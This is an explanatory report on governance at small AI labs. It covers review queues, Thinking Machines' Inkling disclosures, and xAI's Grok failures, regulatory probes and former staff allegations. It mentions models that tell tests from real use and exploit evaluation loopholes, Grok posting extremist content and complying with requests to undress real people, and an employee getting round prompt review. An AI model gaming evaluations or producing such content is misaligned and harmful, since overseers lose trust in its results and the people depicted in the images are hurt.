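# Governance of small AI labs: how fast development can outrun compliance and oversight

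## What a small AI lab is and how review falls behind releases

An AI lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence models or substantially modifies models that others have trained. The best-known labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have thousands of employees. A small lab has tens to a few hundred, but some small labs release capable models to the public within a year or two of being founded. Governance in such a company means the rules and habits by which people decide what to release, check it beforehand and answer for it afterwards.

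Most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks link dangerous model abilities to required safeguards. Voluntary checks are harder to keep up when development is fast. A few engineers can change a product many times a week, but checking each change takes someone with spare time and the authority to reject it, and a small lab may have one such person or none.

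Founders often keep a lab small on purpose. These lean teams have few managers and few specialists in support roles such as law or security. In an opinion piece, *AI-native companies are testing a leaner model of scale*, Teo (2026) cites research on more than 2,900 startups, in which companies built around AI from the start tended to have fewer staff and fewer layers of management. Teo concedes that the findings do not prove that smaller teams are more productive.

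### Three measures of size

"Small" can refer to headcount, revenue or training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Headcount limits how many people can check anything, and revenue limits how much checking a company can buy. Some laws use training compute as a threshold because it is a rough guide to what a model can do, and so to how much a missed fault might matter.

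Whether Thinking Machines Lab counts as small depends on the measure. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded the San Francisco company in February 2025. According to Fortune's *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (2026), it is one of a group of young companies that investors call neolabs, which hope to compete with the leading labs and have in some cases raised very large sums before releasing any product. It is small by headcount. Simplify's *Thinking Machines Lab*, a jobs-site page and not a strong source, lists about 140 staff in April 2026 and roughly 200 by July.

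Thinking Machines also has little revenue compared with its rivals. *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* (The Next Web) gives two unaudited figures for its annualised revenue, one of more than $100 million and one in the "hundreds of millions". *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's has passed $40 billion, so even $400 million would be only about one percent of that.

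Compute is another matter. The lab's first model, Inkling, has 975 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Only 41 billion of them are active for any one token (a fragment of text, image or sound), and Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) puts the training data at 45 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token, two for making a prediction and four for correcting the model afterwards:

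6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That figure is an estimate that did not come from the company, and it covers only the initial training. According to the research group Epoch AI, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Inkling therefore took around a tenth of the computing used for the very largest models, or less. But the lab has committed to use at least a gigawatt of Nvidia systems from early 2027, a scale that only the largest labs have approached, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026). FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and Valuation* cites an estimate of about $50 billion for that capacity.

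A company with about 200 people may soon train models at the same scale as firms many times its size. Headcount is the first limit on its oversight, because reviews take staff time. More compute raises the stakes of each review but doesn't add reviewers.

### Three kinds of checking

A developer needs three kinds of checking. Safety review checks a model or product change for harmful behaviour before it reaches users. Data governance controls what data the company collects, where it comes from, who can access it and how long it is kept. Compliance means meeting legal and contractual duties and being able to prove it.

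Before a lab lets its chatbot remember what users told it last month, somebody should test whether memory makes the bot more likely to play along with a user's delusions. Somebody should also decide where to store the conversations and when to delete them, and check whether the privacy notice or customer contracts promise not to do this. In a large firm, these jobs usually fall to a model-testing or trust-and-safety team, privacy and security staff, lawyers, and internal auditors. These groups report to different managers, and each can usually delay the launch.

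At a lab of 40 people, one engineer may do all the checks, quite possibly the engineer who wrote the memory feature. That engineer has to divide the same hours among them, and is likely to put a customer's security form ahead of a test for delusions because the customer will complain if the form is late, while nobody will complain about the test.

When nobody is assigned a role, people start to treat silence as approval. The engineer assumes that the founder has looked at the change, and the founder assumes that the engineer has. Published templates don't always solve this problem. *Approaches to Responsible Governance of GenAI in Organizations* (Joshi, Hassani and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a review of the main governance frameworks and weekly discussions with industry experts, found that many frameworks do not make clear who is accountable for which task. A lab could adopt one of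 them in full and still have nobody responsible for a given check.

A lab with few staff can still carry out these checks. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes internal and external tests before release, including long conversations in which outside testers tried to draw out harmful behaviour. For biological, chemical and cyber risks, the company also tested variants with refusals suppressed, to see what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. It concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond that already posed by other downloadable models.

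Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) is a five-page disclosure on a European Union form. The lab states that it trained on no user conversations and that its policy is for web crawlers to respect sites' opt-out files. It lists an outside firm, EDPO, as its authorised representative, so it outsourced at least that part of compliance. Some answers give little detail. The lab describes the sites it crawled only by broad type, such as academic or code-related. It gives July 2026 as the latest date of data collection, for a model released on July 15. If that date is exact, staff had at most two weeks to check the last data before release.

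### The queue

Reviews can fall behind even when a lab has formal checks. Suppose a lab has one release gate, a point that no change can pass until a named person has approved it. Changes arrive at an average rate of *a* a week, and the reviewer, when busy, clears them at rate *c*. As long as *a* is below *c*, the average time from submission to approval is 1/(*c* − *a*) weeks.

The formula takes two steps. With random arrivals, the average number of changes in hand, whether waiting or under review, works out at *a*/(*c* − *a*). Since *a* changes enter each week, the average stay is that number divided by *a*, a relation that queueing theorists call Little's law, and the division leaves 1/(*c* − *a*). For a reviewer who can clear ten changes a week:

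| Changes arriving a week | Share of reviewer's time in use | Average time to approval | Changes in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 12 | 100% | no stable average | grows by 2 a week, or 26 in a quarter |

Going from 8 arrivals to 9.5 increases the workload by less than a fifth but quadruples the wait. A founder who glances at the reviewer's calendar can easily miss the problem, because the reviewer still has a little free time at 9.5 arrivals.

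This crude model assumes that changes arrive at random and that review times follow an exponential distribution, which means they vary widely around their average. If every review took the same time, the two weeks at 9.5 arrivals would fall to just over one. If arrivals were also evenly spaced, no change would wait in line unless *a* exceeded *c*. The two weeks is also a long-run average, and a queue that starts empty takes many months to approach it. But real changes bunch up before a launch, which makes waits longer than the formula gives. The least realistic assumption is probably that the reviewer works at the same speed and to the same standard however large the backlog.

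AI coding tools increase *a*. Coding agents write software with little supervision and submit it as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague would normally review before merging it into the product. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's count of more than 17 million pull requests a month from agents in June 2026. It also cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a developer analytics vendor. Between each client organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, median time in review rose by 441.5%, and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%.

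The tools can lower *c* at the same time, because they can produce bigger changes, which take longer to read. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) summarises an earlier Faros study of more than 10,000 developers, which found that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests and that the average pull request grew by 154%. Faros has a commercial interest in findings like these, so evidence from other sources matters.

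*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a single company after it mandated AI coding. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging, though they went through no more rounds of review than before. (*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of 278,790 review conversations, did find 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code.) The company's review queue never regained its earlier speed, and late in the period managers began letting AI approve some changes automatically, which raised *c* by changing what counted as a review.

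*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in public GitHub projects, the share of AI agents' pull requests with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human authors. These figures include reviews by people and by software, and don't measure how careful the reviews were. Still, they are evidence against the idea that large volumes of AI-written code must cause review to collapse.

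It is less clear whether AI reviewers can close the gap. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) tested whether developers who used AI for review had less trouble with volume, and the results did not support the view that AI review solves the problem. The results are correlational, and the interviews suggest that overload drives people to adopt AI review.

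All of this concerns code review in ordinary software work, mostly outside AI labs, and code review is only a stand-in for the three kinds of checking. The outlook may be worse for safety review. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Getting a reliable result therefore takes more work than it did, which lowers *c* even if the pace of coding stays the same.

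### Changes that skip the queue

In the queue model every change at least reaches a reviewer. In a small lab many may not.

In the simplest case, the person who builds a system also approves it. People reviewing their own work look for what they meant it to do, so they miss faults they did not think of while building it. Engineers who direct coding agents may not provide an independent review either, even though they did not write the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research that found human involvement often consisted of steering the agent, without separately judging the result.

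Unwritten knowledge is a slower problem. Six people who share a room don't need a document to explain why their chatbot refuses a certain kind of question. But after one of them leaves, a newcomer may remove the instruction behind that refusal because it looks pointless. Turnover at young labs can be quick. By Simplify's count, four of Thinking Machines' co-founders left between October 2025 and July 2026. The Next Web points out that the company hired a new technical head and later released Inkling, so departures need not stop the work. It is much harder to tell from outside whether anyone there still knows the reasons for old decisions.

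Launch dates give teams a reason to skip review when the queue is long. In the same model, a change submitted a week before launch has an 86% chance of clearing in time when 8 changes arrive a week, but only a 39% chance when 9.5 arrive. If the review isn't finished by the launch date, the team has to choose between a delay that everyone can see and a risk that may never cause harm. Usually nothing goes wrong when they skip the review, so skipping looks sensible the next time.

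### The case for lean teams

The formula has no term for company size. If a ten-person lab makes four changes a week and its reviewer can clear ten, each change is approved in about a day. A large firm may send the same change to three reviewers in turn, and if each takes half a week on average, approval takes a week and a half. Each handover also requires an explanation, and some detail is usually lost. In a small team, the person who reads the user's complaint may well be the person who wrote the feature, and can correct it that afternoon.

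Fixing faults quickly is a safety measure that advocates of formal process tend to undervalue. The harm from faulty changes depends on both how many get through and how long each stays live. A lab that lets through twice as many faults but fixes each in a tenth of the time exposes its users to a fifth as many hours of faulty service.

Compliance has fixed costs. A lawyer needs about as long to read a new statute for a company of 30 as for one of 3,000. One full-time compliance officer is more than 3% of the smaller company's staff but about 0.03% of the larger one's, and the smaller company might otherwise have spent that salary on an engineer who finds faults. If the duties are heavy enough, some small labs will never start, leaving the field to large companies.

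AI may be reducing some of that burden. Erik Bernhardsson, co-founder of the infrastructure company Modal, told Dotan and colleagues that Modal has partly replaced expensive outside security consultants with AI models. Jean-Denis Greze of the startup Town said of continuous security monitoring, "Before it wasn't worth it — now it is." Joshi and colleagues advise building checks into everyday work, which a small team is also well placed to do because it has no separate department to route them through.

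Inkling is a point in favour. Thinking Machines Lab reports that it scored 78.0% on FORTRESS, a benchmark that includes adversarial prompts for dangerous material and on which higher scores are safer. Inkling beat all five other downloadable models in the lab's comparison, as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 65.2% and comes from Google, a company with far more staff. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0%.

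The argument that faults can be repaired quickly holds only if somebody notices the fault and the team can undo the change. An engineer can reverse a bad edit to a chatbot in minutes, but a lab cannot recall leaked customer records or a model whose weights (its trained parameters) are free to download, as Inkling's are. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed indirectly or as role-play, and it advises developers who build on the model to add their own moderation filters.

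## xAI: Grok's failures and the control of changes

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has often repaired faults quickly. Its chatbot, Grok, failed in public four times between February 2025 and January 2026, and xAI stopped the first three failures within about a day of the first complaints. Within months of each repair, Grok failed again.

xAI began in 2023 with 12 founders. In March 2025 it merged with X, Musk's social network, where Grok answers users' posts. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). xAI has since taken the name SpaceX Super Intelligence. Nolan's *X-odus* (2026) reported that six of the founders had left by 11 February. One of them, Jimmy Ba, had led research and safety.

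Nolan counts founders, not total staff, so it is unclear exactly when xAI outgrew the few hundred employees that make a small lab. The latest plausible date is its merger with X, which added the workforce of a global social network. Only the first of the four failures came before the merger.

xAI still belongs here because so few people checked its product. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, an opinion piece, cites internal documents that reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle sets that beside an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of the year, which comes to about 28 million users for each of three people. By training compute xAI was already among the largest labs in the world when it released Grok 3, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy noted that its team had started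 from scratch only about a year before.

### February 2025: an edit that nobody approved

About a week after Grok 3 came out, users on X noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message. Staff can edit it without retraining the model, so one line can change answers in every conversation at once.

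Igor Babuschkin, the co-founder in charge of engineering, blamed the change on one employee, who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Babuschkin said that the employee had thought the change would help and made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He also said that Musk was not involved. xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out. Nolan calls the episode brief but does not give its exact length.

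Babuschkin also said that "the system is working as it should", because xAI let users read its prompts. This openness did expose the edit, but only after it had gone live, and users could not block it. One person could change Grok's public answers about the company's owner without a colleague's approval. xAI lacked working change control, meaning rules on who may alter a live system, who must approve the change and how staff record and reverse it.

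A second approver would almost certainly have caught this edit, because it was one sentence long and its effect was clear to anyone who read it. An automatic test could also have caught it by asking Grok a fixed list of questions about Musk and Trump before and after each edit and flagging answers that changed. xAI had reason to write such a test, because the week before it had patched Grok for answering that both men deserved the death penalty.

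A staged release, in which a change first goes to a small share of users, would have helped less, because an answer that leaves out some sources looks normal to its reader. Users found the fault by reading the prompt, and a staged release would have given fewer of them the chance to do so.

### May 2025: a way round the review

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to X users who had asked about other subjects. Users noticed because the replies made no sense, and by the next day Grok was answering normally. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports xAI's explanation that somebody had altered the prompt to make Grok "provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI did not publish the wording of the change or name the employee who made it.

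This time xAI had a review process, at least on paper. The company conceded that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. IT-Online reported that xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where the public could comment on every change.

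The second promise extended what had worked in February, but the public can still comment only on changes it can see. The first promise matters more, but its value depends on how xAI carried it out. A written rule that two people must approve each edit doesn't stop someone who ignores it. Software can enforce the rule by blocking each change until an account other than the author's has approved it, but administrators can often override the block, so a lab has to restrict that power and log each use of it. xAI did not explain how its employee got round the review, so it is hard to say which of these protections was missing.

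An automatic test would have been a cheap way to find this particular fault. Suppose that only one reply in twenty went off topic. The chance that a test of 100 ordinary questions would turn up at least one bad reply is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

or better than 99%. Nobody would have needed to think of South Africa in advance. The test would only have to flag replies that had nothing to do with the question. A staged release would have worked for the same reason, since a few hundred users would have been enough to reveal the problem. (With one bad reply in 10,000, the same test would have had only a 1% chance, and a staged release would have been the better safeguard.)

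However, both checks, like the second approver, cover only changes made through the normal route to the live system, so an employee who can avoid code review can probably avoid them too. None of the three offers much protection until the lab has closed the other routes.

### July 2025: old instructions in new code

In July xAI made two changes within a few days. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI rewrote Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend to tell the chatbot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". According to Maginative, Musk announced on 4 July that Grok had improved "significantly" and promised that users would notice.

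At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that supplied Grok's instructions on X. xAI said the update restored instructions that engineers had retired but never deleted. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Grok also began to draw on users' existing posts, even those containing extremist views. It posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler.

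The fault was easy to see because Grok was posting in public, but the update stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 PM the next day. Many of those hours fell overnight in California. xAI then suspended Grok's public replies, though users could still talk to it privately. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company apologised, removed the old code, restructured the surrounding system and published the new prompt.

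Musk offered other explanations. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July he said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model. Stale instructions, excessive obedience and poor training data could all have contributed, but deleting the old code fixes only the stale instructions. His 12 July post also shows that the head of the company was editing the prompt himself, which complicates any rule that somebody else must approve each edit.

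A second approver might well have missed this fault, because they would have been reviewing a code change, and the offending sentences were already in the system and may not have appeared in the lines under review. The safeguards that xAI promised in May concerned edits to the prompt, but this text apparently entered the system another way.

It would have been better to test the complete set of instructions after all the code had run. Engineers could have fed Grok the kinds of posts it meets on X, including attempts to bait it, and counted the replies that endorsed extremist views. The fault was so frequent and blatant that this test would probably have taken minutes. Sending the update to 1% of requests first would have cut the number of bad replies about a hundredfold, even if nobody had noticed the fault any sooner. The harm would have fallen by less, because a single post praising Hitler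 can spread in screenshots.

The 4 July rewrite was different because staff knew about it and xAI had published it. To test the new instructions for offensive replies, somebody at xAI would have had to decide how much offence was too much for a chatbot whose instructions encouraged it.

### Winter 2025–26: sexualised images of real people

The sexualized images began when xAI gave all users tools to generate and edit images with Grok in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask it, in a few words, to undress them, and some of the people in the photographs were children.

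The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53%, Computer Weekly reported, and 81% of those images were of people presenting as women. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters that other researchers estimated a total of about 3 million sexualised images. Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. His denial covers only nudity, but many of the images showed women, and sometimes minors, in bikinis or underwear.

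Virginia alleges that xAI, in prompts it published, told Grok to "assume good intent" and explained that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean underage. Nobody at xAI blamed a stray edit this time, and whoever controlled the product could have changed those instructions at any time. If the wording is as Virginia describes, xAI supplied evidence against itself by publishing the prompts.

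Researchers, journalists and X users raised the alarm, so the warning again came from outside the company. The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January. X limited image tools on Grok's account to paying subscribers. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* describes how X also announced blocks on undressing real people, and geoblocking, which stops users from making such images in places where they are illegal. By 15 January X had told Ofcom that the measures were in place, so the tools had run without them for about three weeks, compared with 16 hours for the July update.

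The repairs were incomplete. Virginia alleges that people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. In June, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an elected American official were still accessible on Grok.com, according to a Wired investigation cited in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters tests, without giving their date, in which Grok still made sexualised images after users said the subjects did not consent.

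SpaceX Super Intelligence says it tightened protections promptly once "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. In July 2026, while still called xAI, it sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of making child sexual abuse material with Grok. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that other plaintiffs were suing xAI, arguing that the company itself was responsible. Over four failures, the company had blamed a new recruit, an unnamed employee, old code and its own users.

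An automatic test that asked Grok to undress people in photographs, using pictures of consenting adults, would easily have found the problem before launch. A second approver could probably have predicted the result without running the test, and a staged release would have brought the first complaints while there were fewer victims. But these checks prevent harm only if the people in charge are willing to delay the product when it fails one.

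### Faults and decisions

Adding reviewers shortens the wait for review, but it doesn't change what the lab considers acceptable. So it matters which of Grok's failures were accidents and which followed from what xAI's leaders wanted.

When xAI learned of the February edit, it reversed the edit at once and disowned it, and it did much the same in May. The available evidence, including this response, suggests that both incidents were failures of process, though almost all the evidence about who acted and why comes from xAI. Software-enforced approval and a short set of tests would probably have stopped both.

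In July, xAI seems to have restored Grok's old instructions by accident, and it then withdrew them. However, the company had deliberately asked for a chatbot that offended people, and the old instructions had much the same purpose. Better engineering would have prevented the accident, but Grok would still have had the published instruction to be "politically incorrect".

The images resulted mostly from xAI's own choices. The company had marketed Grok from the outset as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject, and it offered a "Spicy" mode for explicit images. Virginia argues that most major developers blocked all sexualised images to avoid producing them without consent. When the effects became obvious, xAI responded in part by restricting the tools to paying users, which in Virginia's words "simply made that generation profitable". The states suing the company have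 an interest in presenting its conduct as deliberate, but Tangermann reports in *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company’s Carelessness* that two former employees gave The Verge a similar account of its priorities.

SpaceX's own disclosures support that reading. In its 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, the company warned that the Spicy mode and an "Unhinged" voice mode could lead to "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", Gizmodo reported. This had already happened, unlike many of the remote risks that companies list in such filings, and SpaceX still offered both modes.

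There is no public evidence that xAI's leaders wanted users to make undressed images of real people. They may have wanted only to let adults make explicit images of invented people, which is a different decision, and given too little thought to how else the feature would be used. A competent reviewer would have explained that allowing one use was likely to lead to the other, so process was probably part of the failure. But with a safety team of two or three people, working for a chief executive who wanted fewer restrictions, the reviewer could have done little more than object. Hiring ten more people on the same terms would not have changed the outcome. Somebody needed the power to stop the launch, and at xAI that person would probably have had to be independent of Musk.

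### Investigations and penalties

Regulators have that independence, but they have moved slowly. Ofcom opened a formal case on 12 January 2026, within days of first contacting X. On 14 October it was still gathering evidence and had not issued the provisional notice that must come before any finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints about such content. It set aside the duties to protect children from harmful content, without reaching a finding, after X fixed a fault in its age checks that was not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site.

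Ofcom's investigation in the UK concerns X, not xAI, the developer of Grok. In February, Ofcom determined that xAI fell outside its jurisdiction in this investigation (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The Online Safety Act regulates services on which users share content, so Ofcom can examine what X did about images on its network but not how xAI tested the model that made them. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

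The European Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December 2026. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess and reduce their services' risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because it was either part of X or a related system. If the Commission agrees, a platform could no longer leave a chatbot out of its risk assessment by treating it as another company's product. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the same week.

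Malaysia and Indonesia acted fastest, temporarily banning Grok in January. In April, investigations were continuing in Canada, Brazil, California and elsewhere, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). French prosecutors had summoned Musk to answer questions about several allegations, including complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material, but he did not comply.

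In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and its AI subsidiary on 23 November 2026 under consumer protection law. The states argue that the companies misled the public about safeguards, which avoids the harder question of who is legally the author of an image that a user requests and a model makes. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, with the number of violations to be proven at trial. According to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, SpaceX had set aside $530 million as of December 2025 for possible losses in litigation of all kinds, some of which might come from the Grok images. That sum equals the penalty for 212,000 violations at Virginia's rate.

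## What former xAI staff say about safety review

Former xAI staff are the main source on what happened before each Grok release, including who checked a change and whether anyone could stop it. Several spoke in 2026, most of them anonymously. They broadly agree that very few people at xAI checked Grok for harm, but they disagree about who was to blame.

### Two anonymous sources in The Verge

Two former employees described xAI to the news site The Verge in February 2026, the week Jimmy Ba left (Field, 2026, *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*). One of them, who had left earlier that year and asked for anonymity because he feared retaliation, said xAI had let its safety team go and that little review remained beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," he told Field. He also said staff settled many questions about what to release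 in a company-wide group chat that included Musk.

Field does not give the former employee's job, so it is hard to judge how much he knew about the safety team's work. But anyone at the company could have watched the group chat. Such a chat is a poor check on releases because no named person has to approve anything.

The other source had left before the reorganisation that Musk announced that week. He claimed that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety as a form of censorship. He also said that engineers pushed changes straight to the live system and that for a long time no human reviewed them. This is the most useful claim in either interview because it could be checked against xAI's records. It is hard to reconcile with xAI's statement in May 2025 that someone had bypassed an existing review of prompt changes. xAI may have reviewed prompts but not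 other changes, or the source may have been describing an earlier period.

Field added that Musk's new organisation chart did not mention a safety team. The chart had four areas: the main Grok model and voice; coding; images and video; and Macrohard, a project to emulate whole companies in software. This is weak evidence that xAI had no safety team, since a team of two or three could be part of any of the four areas. Tangermann and others reported the same interviews within days but added no new witnesses.

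### The Washington Post on the size of the team

Earlier that month, the Washington Post had published a broader investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. The investigation drew on documents, more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, and several people familiar with Musk's thinking. Some sources spoke anonymously to protect their careers. Two sources said that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, when OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams.

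Vergnolle's opinion piece cites internal documents for that number, but the Post attributes it to people. The number covers only the team that worked on major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok. A few senior leaders shared responsibility for product safety and the model's behaviour, and X had its own safety teams.

Two people told the Post that X's teams had repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and that these teams struggled to find out whom to contact at xAI. X usually caught child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, a method that would miss a picture Grok had just made. If this account is right, somebody in management had been warned fairly precisely of the winter's scandal, and more foresight would not have helped. It is less clear whether the warnings reached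 the people who decided to launch the image tools.

The Post obtained a waiver in which xAI asked staff who worked on training data to accept exposure to sexual and violent content, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. The Post also verified instructions for Grok's companion chatbots, including one to expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" from users. xAI originally told reviewers to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but it had changed that rule by summer 2025, according to two people. From spring 2025 onwards, one person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" somebody, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

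These documents show where xAI was taking the product, but not how many people worked on safety or how reviews were carried out. The Post reports that Grok's turn towards sexual content was well under way by summer, months before xAI's senior safety staff left. This timing counts against the claim, made by the Verge source who called safety a "dead org", that the loss of the safety team was partly to blame. xAI and Musk did not respond to the Post's questions.

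### Sulaiman Ghori and Norman Mu

Sulaiman Ghori, an engineer on Macrohard, used his own name and was still at xAI when he spoke. IBTimes UK's *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job* reports that he appeared on the podcast *Relentless* on 15 January 2026, after less than a year at the company. Four days later he announced that he had left, with "nothing but love" for his colleagues. Many people guessed that he left because he had revealed too much, but Tech Politics' *xAI Engineer Departs Company Days After Viral Podcast Appearance Revealing Internal Insights* says neither Ghori nor xAI confirmed the reason.

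Ghori talked more about the pace of work than about its safety. *Core Ideas* (liamzebedee, 2026), a set of listener's notes posted two days later, records that xAI had no due dates because everything was due "yesterday". According to the notes, teams would try to do a year's work in one month and expect it to take two. The notes list only three layers of management.

Ghori also talked about permits for xAI's data centres. In remarks that Elektrine reposted, he said the land lease was "technically temporary" because this was "the fastest way to get the permitting through". This is about compliance rather than safety review, and the arrangement may have been lawful. But Ghori was describing his employer with some pride and had little reason to make it look careless, so his interview is decent evidence that xAI planned around legal requirements with speed in mind.

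Norman Mu worked much closer to safety review but disclosed much less. He led safety for reasoning and for post-training, the stage at which developers shape how a trained model behaves. *When AI Safety Teams Quit*, published by the little-known site Intelligibberish, names him alongside Vincent Stark, head of product safety, and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. All three announced on X that they were leaving, and none gave a reason. The Post reports, without giving names, that three senior employees with those responsibilities announced their departures in early December 2025.

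Mu's farewell is no evidence of a dispute. Whatever his reasons were, the timing matters because xAI added its image-editing tools to X that same month, while three of the people best placed to object were leaving.

### Devin Kim's allegations

Devin Kim's account is by far the most detailed. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight filed in Santa Clara County, California, on 9 June, alleges that the two companies fired him for raising safety concerns. Ba, his former manager, is not a defendant. A complaint contains one side's allegations and is not sworn evidence.

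Kim worked at Amazon and at Scale AI, which supplies training data, before joining xAI in April 2024. xAI then had about 30 employees, and he at first reported directly to Musk. As the company grew to thousands of workers, he built Starfleet Academy, the platform xAI used to collect training data and evaluate its models. In December 2024 xAI promoted him to lead its research tools, and he began reporting to Ba. He moved full-time to the safety team in July 2025. He could therefore have seen evaluation results for more than a year, but he was on the safety team for only about two months.

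Kim alleges that he gave these warnings:

| Date | Warning | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | xAI put too few people and resources into safety | Ba; Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser |
| January 2025 | Grok could give usable help with bombs or biological weapons | Hendrycks; Ba |
| Summer 2025 | Early results of a study with Hendrycks showed that Grok was biased | Ba |
| July 2025 | xAI should test harder for biological risks and train Grok to refuse dangerous questions | Keiran Paster, who led a research team |
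| August 2025 | A written report found that Grok discriminated against some racial groups | The legal department; Ba |
| 12 September 2025 | Progress on the bias study | Musk |

According to Kim, Ba responded to such concerns by saying "AI safety is useless" and another time said "AI will kill us all anyway". Ba also allegedly resisted adding safeguards to Grok 4 in July 2025. If Kim is right, understaffing was not the only problem. Ba led both research and safety, so Kim was complaining to the person he held responsible, who could also fire him.

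Kim says that Ba fired him on the evening of 15 September 2025, telling him that the safety project was "not working out". Kim called Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected. Ba had Kim end the call, told him again that he was fired and left the room. Hendrycks later told Kim that Ba had kept changing his explanation. That night Kim asked Musk for his job back, but Musk did not reply.

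Kim was fired the week he and Hendrycks had planned to present their work to xAI's leaders, which suggests a link. But Ba and the legal department already had the written report, and Musk had heard about the project three days earlier, so firing Kim could not have kept the findings from them. It could have stopped him from pressing the matter with other leaders, which is closer to what he alleges.

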